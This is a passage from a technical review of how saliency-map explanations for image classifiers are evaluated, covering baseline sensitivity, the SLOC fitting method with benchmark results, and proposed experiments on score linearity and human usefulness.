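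The paper also tested a ResNet-50 with 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. The baselines included constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images that kept only some of the original frequencies. As with the paper's vision transformer, the deletion rankings depended heavily on the baseline. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but the paper argues that this is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network represented very differently from its training images, so a method can score well just by getting past those images quickly. Most of the deletion score came from images that the network represented more like its training images.

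This matters for rescaling because the insertion curve determines the sizes of the scores. If most of the curve comes from unfamiliar images, the early steps partly measure how the model recovers from an odd input. The starting point isn't neutral either, since for most of the baselines in the paper, the model confidently predicted some class from an image that contained only the baseline.

Rankings don't always change with the baseline, though. For the transformer with 16-pixel patches, *Learn to Rank* ranked nine explanation methods, one of them in two versions, in the same order on insertion minus deletion with black, grey and blurred baselines. *Back to the Baseline* had found this score unstable when it compared 12 methods on 10 baselines. The wider range of baselines probably explains much of the disagreement, though the models and methods also differed. A ranking that holds for three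 common baselines may still fail for shuffled pixels or noise.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, found a similar problem when they compared three ways of replacing features in images, sound and brain recordings. They used zeros, interpolation from neighbouring values, and values from an altered copy of the input designed to mislead the model. In all six settings, the explanation method that scored as most faithful depended on the replacement. For images, Grad-CAM scored best with zeros and interpolation, while a smoothed variant of it scored best with the misleading copy. They also ran each test on random scores, for which removing the "most important" features first should do no more damage than removing them last, so any consistent gap must come from the test itself.

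In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) show that what replaces an image patch can change a single method's scores, including their signs. Their flood-detection network labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. They replaced one patch at a time and scored it by how much this lowered the probability of water in the rest of the predicted water area. They tried five replacements: the lowest pixel value, the average background value, a value drawn from the neighbourhood, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order.

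In one group of scenes, with wide rivers and large bodies of water, replacing patches with the average background value made water patches count in favour of the water prediction and background patches count against it. Shuffling the pixels instead reversed both signs, probably because the background value removes the dark signal typical of water, while shuffling keeps the brightness and destroys the shape.

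Schlegel and Hänsch then ran a deletion test on 44 images. In the same group of scenes, when they removed patches in the order given by the maps based on the background value, the overlap between predicted and actual water fell to about 0.3 after 30% of the image was gone. With the maps based on the lowest value, it didn't fall sharply until about 70% was gone. The comparison slightly favours the first set of maps, because the deletion test also replaced water with an average background value. But those maps did poorly in three of the five groups of scenes, so using the same kind of replacement as the test didn't guarantee a good result. The study covers one network and few images, and it doesn't compare different explanation methods.

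Changing the baseline can change the sizes of scores taken from a probability curve, even if the order of the regions stays fixed. Suppose the five-region image starts from a blurred copy instead of an empty canvas, and the curve becomes 0.40, 0.80, 0.90, 0.96, 0.99, 1.00. Region 3's marginal contribution drops from 0.32 to 0.06. Under the scaling rule, region 1 scores about three times as much as region 3 with the empty canvas, but nearly eight times as much with the blurred copy. Blurring probably preserves most of what region 3 shows, so restoring its detail adds little.

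A rescaled map should therefore come with the name of its baseline. Averaging over several baselines would make the scores less dependent on any one of them, but the average of 0.32 and 0.06 is 0.19, which doesn't describe the model's response to either baseline. Reporting the range would be more informative.

### Matching many sets of regions instead of one order

A method can also require the scores to match the model's response on many overlapping sets of regions, rather than following one order. *Soft Local Completeness* (Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) requires the scores to add up to the rise in class probability from the baseline to the full image. Because even a flat map can satisfy this requirement, the paper also applies it to parts of the image.

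Their method, SLOC, works like this:

1. Draw many random masks, each of which shows some patches and blacks out the rest.
2. Run the model on each masked image and record the response $r(m)$, which is the class probability minus the probability on a black image.
3. Find scores $a_i$ whose sum over the visible part is as close as possible to that response, for all the masks together.

The main part of the objective is

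$$\frac{1}{2|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\frac{1}{|m|}\Bigl(r(m)-\sum_{i\in m}a_i\Bigr)^2$$

where $M$ is the set of masks and $|m|$ is the number of visible pixels. Two further terms favour maps that are smooth and have few large scores. The search takes 500 steps and needs only the model's outputs, so it also works when the inside of the model is inaccessible.

In the paper's motivating example, the model's response to an owl photograph is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 when different outer parts of the picture are blacked out. If the scores can't be negative and must add up to 0.8 in every case, the whole 0.8 has to fall in the central strip, which is always visible and contains the owl.

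The marginal contributions are the special case in which the only masks are the first region, the first two regions and so on, with no smoothing. The best scores are then the steps of the insertion curve, and the error is zero. The additional masks usually make a perfect fit impossible, so the method minimises the error instead of requiring it to be zero.

They also make the scores more informative. Earlier, two redundant car wheels, a hammer's head and handle, and two independent regions each received 0.45 when their contributions were averaged over both orders. Minimising the main part of the SLOC objective over every set of the two regions gives 0.675 for each wheel, 0.225 for the head and the handle, and 0.45 for each independent region. Redundant regions score higher because each is enough on its own, while regions that need each other score lower. The wheels' scores add up to 1.35,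 well above the response of 0.90, which suggests that the wheels overlap. Scaling each map from 0 to 1 for display would hide these differences.

On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, SLOC did better on insertion and deletion than every other method tested with these two networks. The SLOC-m variant saves maps during the search and keeps the one with the best insertion-minus-deletion score for each image.

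| Network | Test | SLOC | SLOC-m | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.605 | 0.658 | 0.597 |
| DenseNet-201 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.104 |
| DenseNet-201 | Insertion minus deletion | 0.514 | 0.564 | 0.467 |
| ViT-small | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.665 | 0.703 | 0.608 |
| ViT-small | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
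| ViT-small | Insertion minus deletion | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.420 |

SLOC-m chooses its map by its score on the tests. On DenseNet-201, this added 0.050 to the difference between insertion and deletion, slightly more than SLOC's lead over the best other method. Ordinary SLOC doesn't use the tests to choose its map, so its results are more convincing than MDA's results on the tests MDA optimises.

Two further experiments gave mixed results. The first used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds from which researchers can remove a beak or a wing and see how the model responds. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar image. SLOC scored 0.78 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.73 for the next best method, but only 0.88 against 0.87 on ViT-base. The second experiment measured agreement with object outlines, which are a weak reference.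 SLOC was behind the best method on all three measures, scoring 0.56 against 0.66 on overlap with the object, for instance.

This is encouraging for the idea of fitting scores to the model's responses. But SLOC fits its scores to random sets and then does well on ordered paths. Rescaling takes its scores from one ordered path, so it needs those scores to describe other sets as well. A direct test of the scores' sizes would measure how closely SLOC's scores predict the model's response to masks that weren't used to fit them, but the paper's main results don't include this.

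### The missing experiment

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, ask whether an input with a score of 8 is twice as relevant as one with a score of 4. They consider this hard to test and assume that the scores are roughly linear, because that would be desirable and people often take it for granted. If this assumption holds for rescaled scores, revealing a set of regions with twice the total score of another set should raise the probability by twice as much.

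The comparison of equal gaps with the step-down rule in *Less is More* came closest to testing this, because it kept the order fixed. But its only alternative was ranks, and it measured only correlation. A fuller experiment would go like this:

1. Take the order from an existing saliency map and keep it for the whole experiment.
2. Record one probability curve with one baseline.
3. Give the regions several sets of sizes: the raw scores, the ranks, the scaling rule, MDA's fitted steps and the step-down rule. Add a control in which each score is half the one before.
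4. Draw new sets of regions at random, in many sizes, and run the model on them with the original baseline and with at least one other.
5. Multiply each map by a single number, chosen on separate sets, to put all the maps on the same scale. Then measure how far the sum of the scores in each new set is from the change in probability.

The control in step 3 matters most because it produces a steep, clean map without using the curve. This separates the benefit of a cleaner shape from the benefit of information about the model. If the fitted scores predict the new responses no better than the control does, the curve has contributed only its general shape. If they predict better than the control with the original baseline but not with another, they describe only the model's response to that baseline.

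Step 5 doesn't allow adding a constant to the scores before the test, because that could correct a map with a faint score everywhere, even though the map's ratios are wrong. It would also be worth repeating the measurement in log-odds, which don't saturate.

The test takes a modest amount of compute. With 49 regions, the curve takes 50 runs of the model, and testing 200 new sets with two baselines takes another 400. These 450 runs are less than a tenth of those in MDA's search for an image with 196 patches. Removing one region at a time, as in the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, would add 49 runs for each baseline.

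Random sets also produce unfamiliar images, so a large error could come from the model handling those images poorly and not from the scores. Retraining the model on masked images would reduce this problem. Cai and colleagues propose a version that keeps the highest-scoring features and retrains only the final layer of the classifier. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. But retraining changes the model that the scores are supposed to explain, and their test uses the scores only to decide which features to keep. A better check would use a model like those for FunnyBirds, which were trained on images with missing parts.

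### Whether cleaner maps help people

A rescaled map could be useful even if the sizes of its scores were no more accurate. Someone looking for a planted white circle, for example, may find it faster when the faint background is gone. None of the faithfulness measures can test this, because it is a claim about people.

A map that is easy to read can also mislead. *Back to the Baseline* warns of confirmation bias, in which people accept an explanation because it seems meaningful. A compact highlight on an animal's face looks like a good reason for a classification whether or not the model used the face. Removing faint background scores might increase trust by hiding evidence that would have raised doubts.

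The same control could separate these effects. Participants would see a raw map, a rescaled map or the map with halved scores, all with the scores in the same order. They would then predict how the model classifies the picture with certain regions missing, and state how confident they are. If both steep maps improve predictions equally, the benefit comes from the cleaner display. If they raise only confidence, they are more persuasive but no more useful. The sizes of the rescaled scores would add value only if participants predicted better with them than with the halved scores.
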